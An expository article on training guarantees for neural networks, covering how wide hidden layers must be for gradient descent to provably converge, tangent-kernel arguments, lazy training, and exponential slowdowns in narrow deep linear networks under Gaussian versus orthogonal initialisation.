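# How wide a neural network must be for provable training: deep linear networks and wide nonlinear networks

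## Gradient descent, width and what a training guarantee states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training is the search for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. A training guarantee is a theorem that, for a given network, training method and way of choosing the starting weights, training reduces the error on the examples to its lowest possible value within a stated time. Nearly all such theorems require the network's width, the number of neurons in a hidden layer, to be above some minimum. This minimum ranges from about the dimension of the data to high powers of the number of examples.

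Simple gradient methods bring real networks close to the global optimum, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) observe in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. Classical optimisation theory does not guarantee this, because the training problem of a nonlinear network is highly nonconvex and a downhill search could end at a poor solution. The theorems address why training succeeds anyway, and the leading explanation is that these networks have far more weights than they need.

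### The network, the loss and the method

Sun (2020), in *Optimization for deep learning*, writes a standard feedforward network as

f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} … φ(W₁x)).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each W is a matrix of weights, and φ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. This literature usually uses the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, and the width m is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

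With n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the squared training loss is ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from weights w and repeatedly subtracts the gradient of the loss times a step size η. As η goes to zero, the path becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that ordinary gradient descent usually stays close to this curve for reasonable step sizes.

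"Convergence" can mean several things here. A classical theorem that Sun reviews promises only that every limit point is stationary, meaning that the gradient vanishes there. The loss at such a point may be high, and the theorem does not even exclude that the weights run off to infinity. It also needs one bound on how fast the gradient changes over the whole space, which neural networks do not have. Global convergence is the stronger property: the training loss approaches its lowest possible value. It happens at a linear rate if the gap to that value shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. (The name is a little misleading, since the gap then falls exponentially in the number of steps.)

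### A linear network with a nonconvex loss

A deep linear network has no activation function, so f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₁x. The product of these matrices is a matrix, so the network can compute only linear maps. Training it still differs from ordinary linear regression, because gradient descent adjusts the individual matrices rather than their product.

The smallest case has two weights and one example, x = 1 with y = 1. Up to the factor ½, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². It equals 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex. Wendin and Altafini (2025) work out the same example with an arbitrary positive target in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The origin is a saddle point because the gradient is zero there and, moving away from it, the loss falls along the line w₁ = w₂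 and rises along the line w₁ = −w₂. The minima form the curve w₂ = 1/w₁.

Gradient flow also keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so the starting point determines which minimum the weights reach. Weights that start at (2, 0) end near (2.06, 0.49), while weights that start at (1, −1) converge to the saddle. Random weights have probability zero of starting exactly on the line w₂ = −w₁, but training can still be slow near saddles, and in narrow networks with many layers this can make the training time exponential in L.

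The loss is generally non-convex even in a small neighbourhood of a minimum. Liu, Zhu and Belkin point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that when a model has surplus weights, its minima generally form a curved set, so a midpoint between two of them lies off the set. In the example, (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8) are both minima, but their midpoint has a small positive loss. Any proof of global convergence must therefore rely on something other than convexity.

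### Two meanings of overparameterisation

Researchers call both linear and nonlinear networks overparameterised, but they are counting against different things.

A deep linear network is overparameterized when it has more weights than it needs to represent the solution, and Wendin and Altafini use the word in this sense. A linear map from 10 inputs to 1 output needs 10 weights. Three matrices with hidden width 100 have 1,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 11,100 weights but represent exactly the same maps, so the extra weights don't help the network fit the data. For example, on the two examples (x = 1, y = 1) and (x = 2, y = 3), the best map of the form y = wx has w = 1.4 and a loss of 0.1. Adding more factors can't lower that loss, so global convergence here means reaching 0.1.

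For a nonlinear network, overparameterisation is judged by comparing the number of weights with the number of training examples, n. Liu and colleagues treat each example as one equation that the weights must satisfy, so a network with a single output is overparameterised when it has more than n weights. One then expects many weight settings to give zero loss, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari warn that counting weights does not prove this, since a function may depend on only a few of them. (The linear network with 11,100 weights is effectively such a function.) The condition is also easy to meet. A two-layer network of width m with d inputs has m(d + 1) weights, so with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, a width of 10 is enough. The training guarantees require much greater width because they have to show that gradient descent finds a solution, not just that one exists.

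### The parts of a guarantee

Two theorems are good examples of training guarantees. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) covers two-layer ReLU networks, and *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) covers linear networks of any depth.

| Part | Two-layer ReLU network | Deep linear network |
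|---|---|---|
| Architecture | one hidden layer of m neurons, output scaled by 1/√m | L matrices, every hidden layer of width m |
| Data | inputs of length 1, no two parallel; bounded labels | no assumption |
| Starting weights | Gaussian first layer; output weights +1 or −1 at random | Gaussian in every layer |
| Layers in training | the first only | all |
| Width | Ω(n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)) | Ω̃(L·r·κ³·d_out) |
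| Step size η | O(λ₀/n²) | at most d_out/(3L·λ_max) |
| Speed, per step | squared error shrinks by a factor 1 − ηλ₀/2 | loss gap shrinks by a factor 1 − Θ(1/κ) |

δ is the probability that the guarantee fails because of the random initialization, and d_out is the number of outputs. The rank r is the number of independent directions among the inputs. The Gram matrix of the data holds the inner products of all pairs of inputs. Its largest eigenvalue is λ_max, and its condition number κ is the ratio of λ_max to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. λ₀ comes from the ReLU network's version of this matrix, which the next part derives. The table's width for linear networks also assumes that the best linear map is of moderate size, and the speed for linear networks holds for a step size near the maximum.

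Each row matters when comparing two results. For example, a theorem about training only the first layer covers a different procedure from one about training all layers. Du and colleagues also prove a version for gradient flow on both layers, but the required width has an extra logarithmic factor.

Starting weights are mainly chosen by Gaussian or orthogonal initialisation. Gaussian initialisation draws every weight independently from a normal distribution, scaled so that a signal keeps its size on average as it passes through the layers. Sun describes two common rules for the variance. The Xavier rule sets it to 2 divided by the sum of a layer's input and output widths, and the Kaiming rule sets it to 2 divided by the input width, to compensate for the half of the signal that a ReLU cuts off. Orthogonal initialisation draws whole matrices at random from scaled rotations and reflections, which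 preserve lengths exactly rather than only on average.

The letters O, Ω and Θ mean that a quantity grows at most as fast as, at least as fast as, and at the same rate as another, up to constant factors. For example, 3n² + 10n is Θ(n²) because it lies between 3n² and 4n² for all n ≥ 10. It is also O(n³) and Ω(n), but these bounds are less informative. A tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored too, so n² log n is Õ(n²).

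Ω(n⁶) omits the constant, so it does not give a specific number of neurons, but it does show how the required width grows. If λ₀ and δ stay the same, doubling the number of examples multiplies the required width by 64. This width is sufficient for the guarantee, but narrower networks may also train well even though the proof does not cover them. Du and Hu likewise leave open whether the width they require is necessary.

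### The error equation

Most of the proofs track the n errors rather than the weights, which are many and move in complicated ways. Let e be the vector of errors eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, so that the loss is ½‖e‖². Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights.

By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀe, so gradient flow moves the weights at speed dw/dt = −Jᵀe. The errors change at J times that speed, which gives

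de/dt = −JJᵀe = −Ke.

The n × n matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of their gradients, and it measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also moves the output on the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) introduces the equation through ordinary least squares, where J is the data matrix and K never changes. For a network, the equation has the same form, but K depends on the current weights.

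K has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose its smallest one stays at or above some λ > 0 throughout training. Then

d/dt ½‖e‖² = −eᵀKe ≤ −λ‖e‖²,

and hence ‖e(t)‖² ≤ exp(−2λt)‖e(0)‖². The loss goes to zero at a linear rate. K is free to move around during training, as Zhao stresses, as long as the lower bound holds. The same bound takes care of the nonconvexity, since the squared length of the loss gradient is eᵀKe, which cannot vanish unless the errors do. In the example with two weights, K is the single number w₁² + w₂². It is zero only at the origin, which is where the saddle point was.

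With steps of finite size, the equation becomes e(k+1) ≈ (I − ηK)e(k), with an error of order η². The largest eigenvalue of K then limits the step size, while the smallest still sets the speed of convergence.

### Two examples with numbers

For the linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient of f(x) with respect to w is x. If two inputs have length 1 and inner product 0.8, K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.8, for errors that are equal on the two inputs, and 0.2, for errors that are equal and opposite.

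Suppose the model's initial error is 2 on the first example and 0 on the second. The error vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which decays as exp(−1.8t), and (1, −1), which decays as exp(−0.2t). At t = 1 the errors are about 0.98 and −0.65. Because the two inputs are so similar, reducing the first error has made the second prediction worse. By t = 10 the errors are 0.135 and −0.135, and the loss has dropped from 2 to 0.018. The general bound with λ = 0.2 guarantees a loss of at most 0.037 at that time.

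Gradient descent with η = 1/1.8 multiplies the slow part by 1 − 0.2/1.8 = 0.89 at each step, so it takes 59 steps to shrink that part a thousandfold. This factor is 1 − 1/κ, where κ = 1.8/0.2 = 9 is the condition number of these data. The linear column of the table shows the same dependence on κ.

If the inner product rises to 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue falls to 0.01 and the slow part takes twenty times as long. At 1 the inputs coincide, the eigenvalue is 0, and the network cannot fit two different labels. This is why guarantees for nonlinear networks assume that the inputs are separated. For the ReLU network of Du and colleagues, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the random start when the width is infinite, and they prove that it is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For the two inputs with inner product 0.8, λ₀ is about 0.18.

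*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this argument, relying on a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue to show that the training error decays exponentially. Its further claim that the error never decays when this eigenvalue is zero is too strong. With two identical inputs, an error of (1, 1) still decays to zero, and only the component along (1, −1) stays fixed. Even when the eigenvalue is positive, the decay rate it guarantees can be too slow to be useful in practice. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) shows that this rate tends to zero as the number of examples grows.

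### Where width comes in

The remaining step is to show that K stays well away from zero during training. The argument risks being circular, because the errors shrink if K stays positive, K stays positive if the weights stay near their start, and the weights stay near their start if the errors shrink quickly. Zhao describes how to avoid this. We first assume that K is well behaved up to some time. The decay of the errors then bounds the total distance the weights travel by (√Λ/λ)‖e(0)‖, where Λ is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of K. If that distance is too short for K to stop being well behaved, K remains so past the assumed time, and therefore throughout training.

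Making the network wide enough keeps the weights close to their initial values. In the ReLU theorem of Du and colleagues, each neuron's weights move by at most √n‖e(0)‖/(√m λ₀), which shrinks as the width m grows. With many neurons, each has to change only slightly for the output to change a lot.

Du and Hu's proof for linear networks uses the same kind of equation but first discards the part of the labels that no linear map can fit, which leaves r effective examples instead of n. The kernel is then a sum of L terms, one for each layer, and they show that its smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant times L/d_out times the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the data's Gram matrix. The number of examples does not appear in their width requirement, whereas a proof that a nonlinear network can fit arbitrary labels must control the error in all n directions.

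### Lazy training

If K hardly changes, the error follows the same equation as in a linear model, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training, meaning that the paths of the network and its linear approximation stay close until training stops. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) shows that K is exactly constant at infinite width with the standard scaling.

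However, width itself does not make training lazy. For the squared loss, a test from Chizat and colleagues multiplies the size of the initial error by the size of the model's second derivative, then divides by the square of the size of its first derivative. Training is lazy if the result is far below 1. The product w₁w₂ with target 1 is a network of width one, and starting it from (a, 0) gives a result of 1/a². Changing only a, the scale of the starting weights, can therefore make training lazy or not. At a = 10 the result is 0.01, and K goes from 100 to 100.02 over the whole of training. At a = 0.1 the result is 100, and K grows two-hundredfold, from 0.01 to 2.

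In a wide two-layer network, the scale comes from the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Chizat and colleagues prove that with a factor of 1/√m, as in the ReLU theorem above, training becomes lazy as m grows, though they doubt that this explains the success of networks in practice. A factor of 1/m makes the output an average over neurons, and under this mean-field scaling individual neurons move substantially even at infinite width. The error equation still holds, but widening the network no longer shrinks the change in K, so a proof must keep K's smallest eigenvalue above zero in some other way or use a different argument.

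## Narrow deep linear networks: training time exponential in depth

The loss of a deep linear network has no local minima above the global minimum, but training can still be slow. In narrow networks with standard random starting weights, the number of gradient descent steps can grow exponentially with depth. A training guarantee therefore requires more width or different starting weights.

### Local minima and saddle points

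Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik conjectured in 1989 that every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared loss is a global minimum. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved this for any depth and any widths, under mild conditions on the data (for example, the inputs must span the input space). It also proved that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) extended the result on local minima to every convex differentiable loss and dropped the conditions on the data, but it requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

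In their proof, Laurent and von Brecht consider a local minimum where the layers before the last map some input direction to zero. Some directions in the hidden layers then receive no signal, and the weights attached to them can change without changing the product of the matrices. These altered networks are also local minima, so the gradient is zero at all of them. This is possible only if the loss has zero gradient with respect to the product. Since the loss is convex in the product, the product must be the best linear map.

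Neither theorem limits how long gradient descent spends near a saddle point. That time depends on how quickly the loss falls away from the saddle. An example is a network with one weight per layer, the target 1 and the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)², which is 0.5 at the origin. Moving every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01 with two layers, 0.001 with three and 10⁻¹⁰ with ten.

In the two-layer case, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has a negative eigenvalue at the origin, which marks a direction of descent. Such a saddle is called strict. With three or more layers, every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the saddle is non-strict. Kawaguchi proved that all saddles are strict in networks with two weight matrices, and that non-strict saddles exist in networks with three or more. (Kawaguchi counts the input as a layer, so the paper's "three-layer" network has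 two matrices.) The distinction matters because gradient methods are known to escape strict saddles eventually, and some variants do so in polynomial time. Kawaguchi left open how to handle non-strict saddles efficiently.

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, worked out exactly which saddles are non-strict. At such a point, the product of the matrices is the best linear map of some rank r below the width of the narrowest layer, and the individual matrices satisfy a condition on their ranks, which holds, for instance, if three of them have rank exactly r. The origin is the case r = 0. There is one loss value for each such r, and training can stall at any of these values.

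Achour and colleagues also tested the effect in a linear network of depth 5, trained on random data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but usually needed many more passes over the data to leave the non-strict ones. The loss barely changes during that time, so an observer could mistake the plateau for the end of training.

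A simple equation gives the length of the plateau around the origin. If all L weights in a chain have the same value z and the target is σ, then under gradient flow, as Wendin and Altafini show,

dz/dt = z^(L−1)(σ − z^L).

Near zero the speed is about σz^(L−1), which is very small when L is large. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) proves the corresponding result for matrices with small random weights of scale s. Up to constants, the time to escape the region near zero is log(1/s) with two layers and s^−(L−2) with three or more. For s = 0.1, this gives about 2 for two layers, 10 for three and 100 million for ten. The improvement in the paper's title refers to training time measured after the escape, when a deeper network learns faster on some tasks.

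### Networks one neuron wide

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that the Xavier rule, which uses larger starting weights, does not help avoid the plateau when every layer, including the input and output, has a single neuron.

The network then computes w_L⋯w₁x, and the Xavier rule draws each weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem covers losses that increase with the product w_L⋯w₁ from −½ upwards and reach their lowest values only below −½, such as the squared loss for the example x = 1, y = −1. A mirror-image result holds for positive targets. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(L)), gradient descent needs at least exp(Ω(L)) steps to bring the loss within a fixed distance of its minimum. This holds for any step size up to exp(cL), where c is a positive constant.

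This happens because a product of many random numbers is usually tiny. A standard normal weight has a mean absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The weights are independent, so the expected absolute value of a product of 50 of them is 0.798⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others, so every gradient is about this small. The mean square of the product is exactly 1, as Xavier initialization is designed to ensure, but only because rare initializations give enormous products. A typical product of 50 weights is about 10⁻¹⁴.

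These starting points are also close to non-strict saddles, although most of the weights are not small. Among 50 standard normal weights, the three smallest have absolute values of roughly 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075. Setting those three to zero gives a non-strict saddle only about 0.09 away from the starting point, while the vector of all 50 weights has a length of about 7.

The main difficulty of the proof is showing that the gradient, which is small at the start, does not grow quickly enough to make its small initial size harmless. Shamir shows that the gradient stays below about exp(−2CL) everywhere within a distance of about exp(−CL) from the start, for some constant C. Even with a step size of exp(CL/2), gradient descent takes about exp(CL/2) steps to leave this region, up to a factor of order L. Inside the region the product stays near zero, so the loss stays well above its minimum.

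Shamir's second theorem covers initialization near the identity, which imitates residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to its input. At width one, every weight starts close to 1 and the product of the weights starts between two positive constants. The gradient is not small at first, but if the target is −1, the product has to change sign, so some weight has to cross zero. All the weights shrink together on the way, which makes their product, and therefore the gradient, very small.

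For example, when 50 weights have all fallen to 0.75, the product of 49 of them is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 0.1, the weights take more than a million steps to fall by another 0.1, and progress keeps slowing. The theorem again gives a lower bound of exp(Ω(L)) steps for any step size below a constant. If all the weights start at exactly 1, they stay equal and shrink towards zero forever, so training never succeeds.

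Small differences between the weights prevent this. As in the example with two weights, the differences between the squared weights stay constant under gradient flow, so the smallest weight reaches zero while the others are still away from it. Once it crosses zero, the product has the right sign and all the weights grow in size again. Shamir uses this pattern to prove a nearly matching upper bound for the squared loss with a negative target. If the starting weights are bounded and their sizes differ by at least an inverse power of L, gradient descent with a suitably small step size reaches a loss of ε within exp(Õ(L))·max{1, log(1/ε)} steps. It therefore reaches the global minimum from these starts in time at most exponential in the depth, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

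### An experiment with 25 × 25 matrices

Width one is an extreme case, so Shamir tested whether the slowdown also appears with larger matrices. Each network was a product of 25 × 25 matrices, and the target was minus the identity matrix. Shamir ran 50 trials at each depth from 2 to 8, with a step size of 0.001. A trial ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps.

| Start | Variance of the random entries at depth L | Growth of training time with depth |
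|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 1/25 | exponential |
| Identity plus noise | 1/(25L) | no exponential growth |
| Identity plus smaller noise | 1/(25L)² | exponential |

Shamir's averages exclude the trials that hit the cap, so the true averages are higher at the depths where this happened. The two near-identity starts differ only in the amount of noise, so a proof of fast training from such a start may have to depend on the exact variance.

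Shamir suggests a geometric reason why matrices can do better than single weights. A single weight cannot change sign without passing through zero, where the gradients vanish, but a matrix can go around the zero matrix, and gradient descent often seems to find such a route. In further experiments with other objectives, Shamir found that exponential time was possible but not particularly common. The experiment here used a target chosen to be difficult, and its seven depths are few for establishing an exponential law. It still shows that 25 neurons per layer do not always prevent the problem, even in a network with only 8 layers. This is consistent with Du and Hu's bound, which for these data already requires a width of 625 times the depth before constants.

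### Gaussian weights in wider networks

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, extended the negative result from width one to any width that grows more slowly than the depth L. They assume that all layer widths, including the input and output dimensions, are at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. They also assume that the starting weights are Gaussian, the depth is large, and some linear map fits the labels perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is 0. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any step size up to exp(cL^γ), the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for the first exp(Ω(L^γ)) steps, with probability at least 0.9. Here ‖Y‖² is the sum of the squared labels. A network that outputs zero on every example has a loss of ½‖Y‖², so the network learns almost nothing during these steps.

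The proof follows the length of a signal through the layers. A Gaussian layer of width m, scaled to preserve the squared length on average, multiplies the squared length of any fixed vector by a random factor Z. The quantity mZ is a sum of m squared standard normal numbers, so it has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. The mean of Z is 1, but the mean of its square root is smaller, and Hu and colleagues bound it by 1 − 0.1/m. (The exact value is close to 1 − 1/(4m) unless m is very small.) The factors of different layers are independent, so these means multiply. For a vector of length 1, the expected length after all L layers is:

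| Width m | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The expected length is roughly exp(−L/(4m)), so it depends mainly on the ratio of depth L to width m. The row for m = 1 is Shamir's case, with the factor of 0.80 per layer. If the width is at most of order L^(1−γ), then L/m is at least of order L^γ, which gives the exponent in the theorem.

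Hu and colleagues then extend the bound from one vector to all vectors by checking a finite grid of directions. They show that every product of at least L/10 consecutive layers is exponentially small, while shorter products are at most polynomially large in L. The gradient for one layer contains the product of the layers before it and the product of the layers after it. At least one of these is long enough to be exponentially small, so the gradient is also exponentially small. Much as in Shamir's proof, the gradient stays this small throughout a neighbourhood of the start, so gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave it.

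The strength of the result depends on γ. At constant width, γ is 1 and the training time is exponential in L. At a width of √L, it is exponential only in √L. At a width of L^0.9, the exponent is proportional to L^0.1, which is only about 2 for a network of 1,000 layers, so the bound is weak unless the network is extremely deep. Still, the result implies that guaranteeing polynomial training time from a Gaussian start requires the width to grow almost in proportion to the depth, and Du and Hu's theorem shows that proportional growth is enough, up to logarithms. Achour and colleagues connect that theorem to the loss landscape. In Du and Hu's proof, the product of all the matrices after the first keeps full rank throughout training, which rules out encountering a non-strict saddle.

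Hu and colleagues also trained networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths up to 700 on a synthetic dataset of 16 examples, and compared their losses after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. With Gaussian initialization, the minimum width at which networks trained within these steps was roughly proportional to depth. The theorem requires the input dimension, as well as the hidden widths, to be small compared with the depth, but the inputs in this experiment had 1,024 dimensions, more than the depth of any network tested. The slowdown therefore seems to depend mainly on the hidden widths.

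The theorem applies only when the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, which excludes near-identity and orthogonal initializations. It also requires the mean squared output to grow at most polynomially with depth, which rules out scaling up the weights to cancel the shrinkage. At width one and depth 50, for example, keeping a typical product near 1 would require multiplying every weight by about 1.9, and the mean squared output would then exceed 10²⁷. The theorem also excludes layers whose initial weights are extremely small.

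Both negative results apply to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size. Shamir mentions random noise in the updates and adaptive step sizes as possible ways to avoid them. Achour and colleagues' runs with Adam suggest that adaptive steps alone do not remove the plateaus, but those runs started near chosen saddles rather than from standard random weights.

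## Wide deep linear networks: Gaussian and orthogonal starting weights

If its hidden layers are wide enough, a deep linear network with ordinary random starting weights trains in polynomial time. Du and Hu proved this in 2019 for Gaussian weights and a width proportional to the depth L. Hu and colleagues then showed that with orthogonal starting weights the width need not grow with L at all. Neither requirement contains n, the number of training examples. (Other theorems, such as the one in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018), allow hidden layers as narrow as the data but restrict the starting weights.)

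### The theorem for Gaussian weights

Du and Hu draw every weight from the standard normal distribution and divide the output by √(m^(L−1)·d_out). This has the same effect as Xavier initialization. Let Φ be the best linear map for the data, and let ‖Φ‖ be the largest factor by which it stretches any input. If several maps are equally good, Φ is one with the smallest such factor. The theorem requires

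m ≥ C·L·max{r·κ³·d_out·(1 + ‖Φ‖²), r·κ³·log(r/δ), log L},

where C is a large constant that Du and Hu do not specify. Let λ_min be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the data's Gram matrix, so that κ = λ_max/λ_min. For any step size η up to d_out/(3L·λ_max), with probability at least 1 − δ, every step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most

1 − ηL·λ_min/(4d_out).

The first term in the maximum usually determines the required width. The term with log(r/δ) can be larger when the network has few outputs and δ is very small, and log L matters only when the network is extremely deep.

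At the largest allowed step size the factor is 1 − 1/(12κ), so gradient descent needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps to bring the gap down to ε, the same order as for ordinary linear regression. The constants are worse, though. For κ = 9, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold smaller gap after 743 steps, while gradient descent on linear regression with step size 1/λ_max achieves this reduction in 30.

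The required width scales as κ³, so it is very sensitive to the data. If a strong correlation between two inputs doubles κ, the required width increases eightfold.

### Replacing n examples with r

Why doesn't n appear? Put the inputs into the columns of a matrix X and the labels into the columns of Y. For any linear map W, the training loss splits into two parts:

½‖WX − Y‖² = ½‖(W − Φ)X‖² + ½‖ΦX − Y‖².

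The cross term vanishes because the regression loss has zero gradient at Φ. The last part is the lowest possible loss, which doesn't depend on the weights. The other part depends on the inputs only through XXᵀ, a d × d matrix of rank r, which equals X̄X̄ᵀ for some matrix X̄ with only r columns. Replacing the data with the r columns of X̄ as inputs and ΦX̄ as labels, which a linear map fits perfectly, therefore changes the loss only by a constant. The gradients stay the same, so gradient descent takes exactly the same path.

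For the two examples (x = 1, y = 1) and (x = 2, y = 3) from the first section, XXᵀ = 1 + 4 = 5 and the best map is 1.4. One example with input √5 and label 1.4√5 can replace both, because its loss is 2.5(w − 1.4)² and the original loss is 2.5(w − 1.4)² + 0.1, which differs only by a constant. Similarly, 60,000 images of 784 pixels each reduce to at most 784 artificial examples.

The rank r can't exceed n, so when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the required width grows with n. Once the inputs span the input space, adding examples changes the required width only through κ and Φ. Because the loss is a sum over examples, adding examples also increases λ_max, which lowers the allowed step size. But λ_min usually grows too, so the number of steps stays about the same.

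### The kernel as a sum over layers

The proof follows the network's outputs on the r artificial examples, using the error equation from the first section. In this setting Du and Hu write P for the tangent kernel. To see what it contains, divide each weight matrix by √m and call the result Vᵢ. Then let

- Fᵢ = Vᵢ₋₁⋯V₁X, the data as they arrive at layer i;
- Gᵢ = V_L⋯Vᵢ₊₁, the map from the output of layer i to the end of the network.

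For the first layer, F₁ is X itself, and for the last layer, G_L is the identity. The kernel is

P = (1/d_out) Σᵢ (FᵢᵀFᵢ) ⊗ (GᵢGᵢᵀ),

with one term for each of the L layers. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Both factors appear because the gradient for layer i combines the signal arriving from below with the error passed back from above. A change in that layer then has to travel through the same layers to reach the output. For the network w₂w₁ with one example x = 1, the first layer contributes w₂² and the second w₁², which gives the kernel w₁² + w₂² found earlier.

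Every eigenvalue of a Kronecker product is an eigenvalue of one factor times an eigenvalue of the other. P is a sum of positive semidefinite terms, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least the sum of their smallest eigenvalues, and its largest is at most the sum of their largest. We can therefore bound the eigenvalues of P by bounding the singular values of each Fᵢ and Gᵢ.

Suppose for a moment that the layers preserve lengths exactly. Then every term equals XᵀX ⊗ I, and

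P = (L/d_out)·XᵀX ⊗ I.

This is the kernel of linear regression multiplied by L/d_out. All L layers correct the same error at once, so a step of a given size has L times the effect. The allowed step size therefore has L in the denominator, and the number of steps does not depend on depth.

### How well Gaussian layers preserve lengths

Gaussian layers shrink a signal exponentially with depth when the network is narrow. In a wide network, each layer nearly preserves the signal's length, but small deviations build up. After q layers of width m, the logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of about √(q/2m), so the length typically changes by about 7% when the width is 100 times the number of layers. Du and Hu prove that a given vector keeps its length to within 10% with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(m/q)).

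They then extend this from one vector to all the vectors that matter by checking a fine grid of directions. The data span r directions and the output errors span d_out, so the number of grid points is exponential in r or d_out. For the bound to hold at every grid point, m/L must be larger than both d_out and r·log κ, up to constants. At the start, the singular values of every Fᵢ then lie between 0.8√λ_min and 1.2√λ_max, and those of every Gᵢ lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

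The middle of the network has m directions, so the grid grows with the width and the argument fails. The difficulty is not only in the proof, since a square Gaussian matrix of any large width does stretch some direction to about twice its length and nearly flatten another. Du and Hu therefore prove only that products of consecutive hidden layers lengthen no vector by more than a factor of order √L. This weaker bound is enough, but it increases the required width.

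### The induction

Lengths also have to be preserved after training has changed the weights. Du and Hu prove three statements together, one step at a time:

- the loss has fallen at least as fast as the theorem promises;
- the partial products Fᵢ and Gᵢ still have singular values within slightly wider limits, with 0.75 and 1.25 in place of 0.8 and 1.2;
- no weight matrix has moved farther than a fixed distance R from its start.

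All three hold at step zero, and together they carry over from each step to the next.

**Weights move little.** As long as the partial products are under control, the gradient for any layer is at most 3√(d_out⁻¹·λ_max·loss). The loss falls geometrically, so the gradients do too, and the total distance is at most the sum of a geometric series. The step size cancels from this sum, which comes to

R = 24√(ℓ₀·d_out·λ_max)/(L·λ_min),

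where ℓ₀ is a bound on the initial loss. The width m does not appear in R. After division by √m, each matrix Vᵢ moves by at most R/√m, which widening the network makes as small as necessary. R also contains 1/L, because the layers share the work of changing the output.

**Singular values change little.** If each layer changes slightly, the product of several layers equals the original product plus terms in which one or more layers are replaced by their changes. At most Lˢ terms have s replacements. In each of these terms, the replacements contribute a factor of (R/√m)ˢ, and each unchanged stretch between them contributes a factor of up to √L. The total is small if L^(3/2)·R/√m is small, so m must be much larger than L³R². Since R² contains a factor of 1/L², the required width has only one factor of L. For products that include the data, which can be as large as √λ_max, the change must also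 be small compared with √λ_min, so the required width has another factor of κ.

Under these limits, the eigenvalues of P lie between 0.3L·λ_min/d_out and 3L·λ_max/d_out. The error equation omits terms of order η² and higher, but if the network is wide enough, these cancel at most a sixth of the guaranteed decrease. The loss therefore falls at the claimed rate for one more step.

The width in the theorem comes from the middle part. The initial loss is at most of order r·λ_max·(1 + ‖Φ‖²), apart from a logarithmic term. Substituting this bound into L³R²κ gives L·r·κ³·d_out·(1 + ‖Φ‖²).

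The lower bound for Gaussian starting weights settles how the required width depends on depth, up to small factors, but the powers of κ and r may come only from the method of proof.

### Orthogonal weights

Hu and colleagues keep the same argument and change only the starting weights, drawing each matrix at random from the scaled orthogonal matrices. Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input and the output. After division by √m, the first layer preserves the length of every input, the square middle matrices preserve all lengths, and the last layer preserves the lengths of errors passed back through it. Products of these matrices preserve lengths in the same way. The formula P = (L/d_out)·XᵀX ⊗ I therefore holds exactly at the start, for any depth and any allowed width.

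The one exception is the product of all L layers, which maps d inputs to d_out outputs and has a random size. It matters only for the initial loss.

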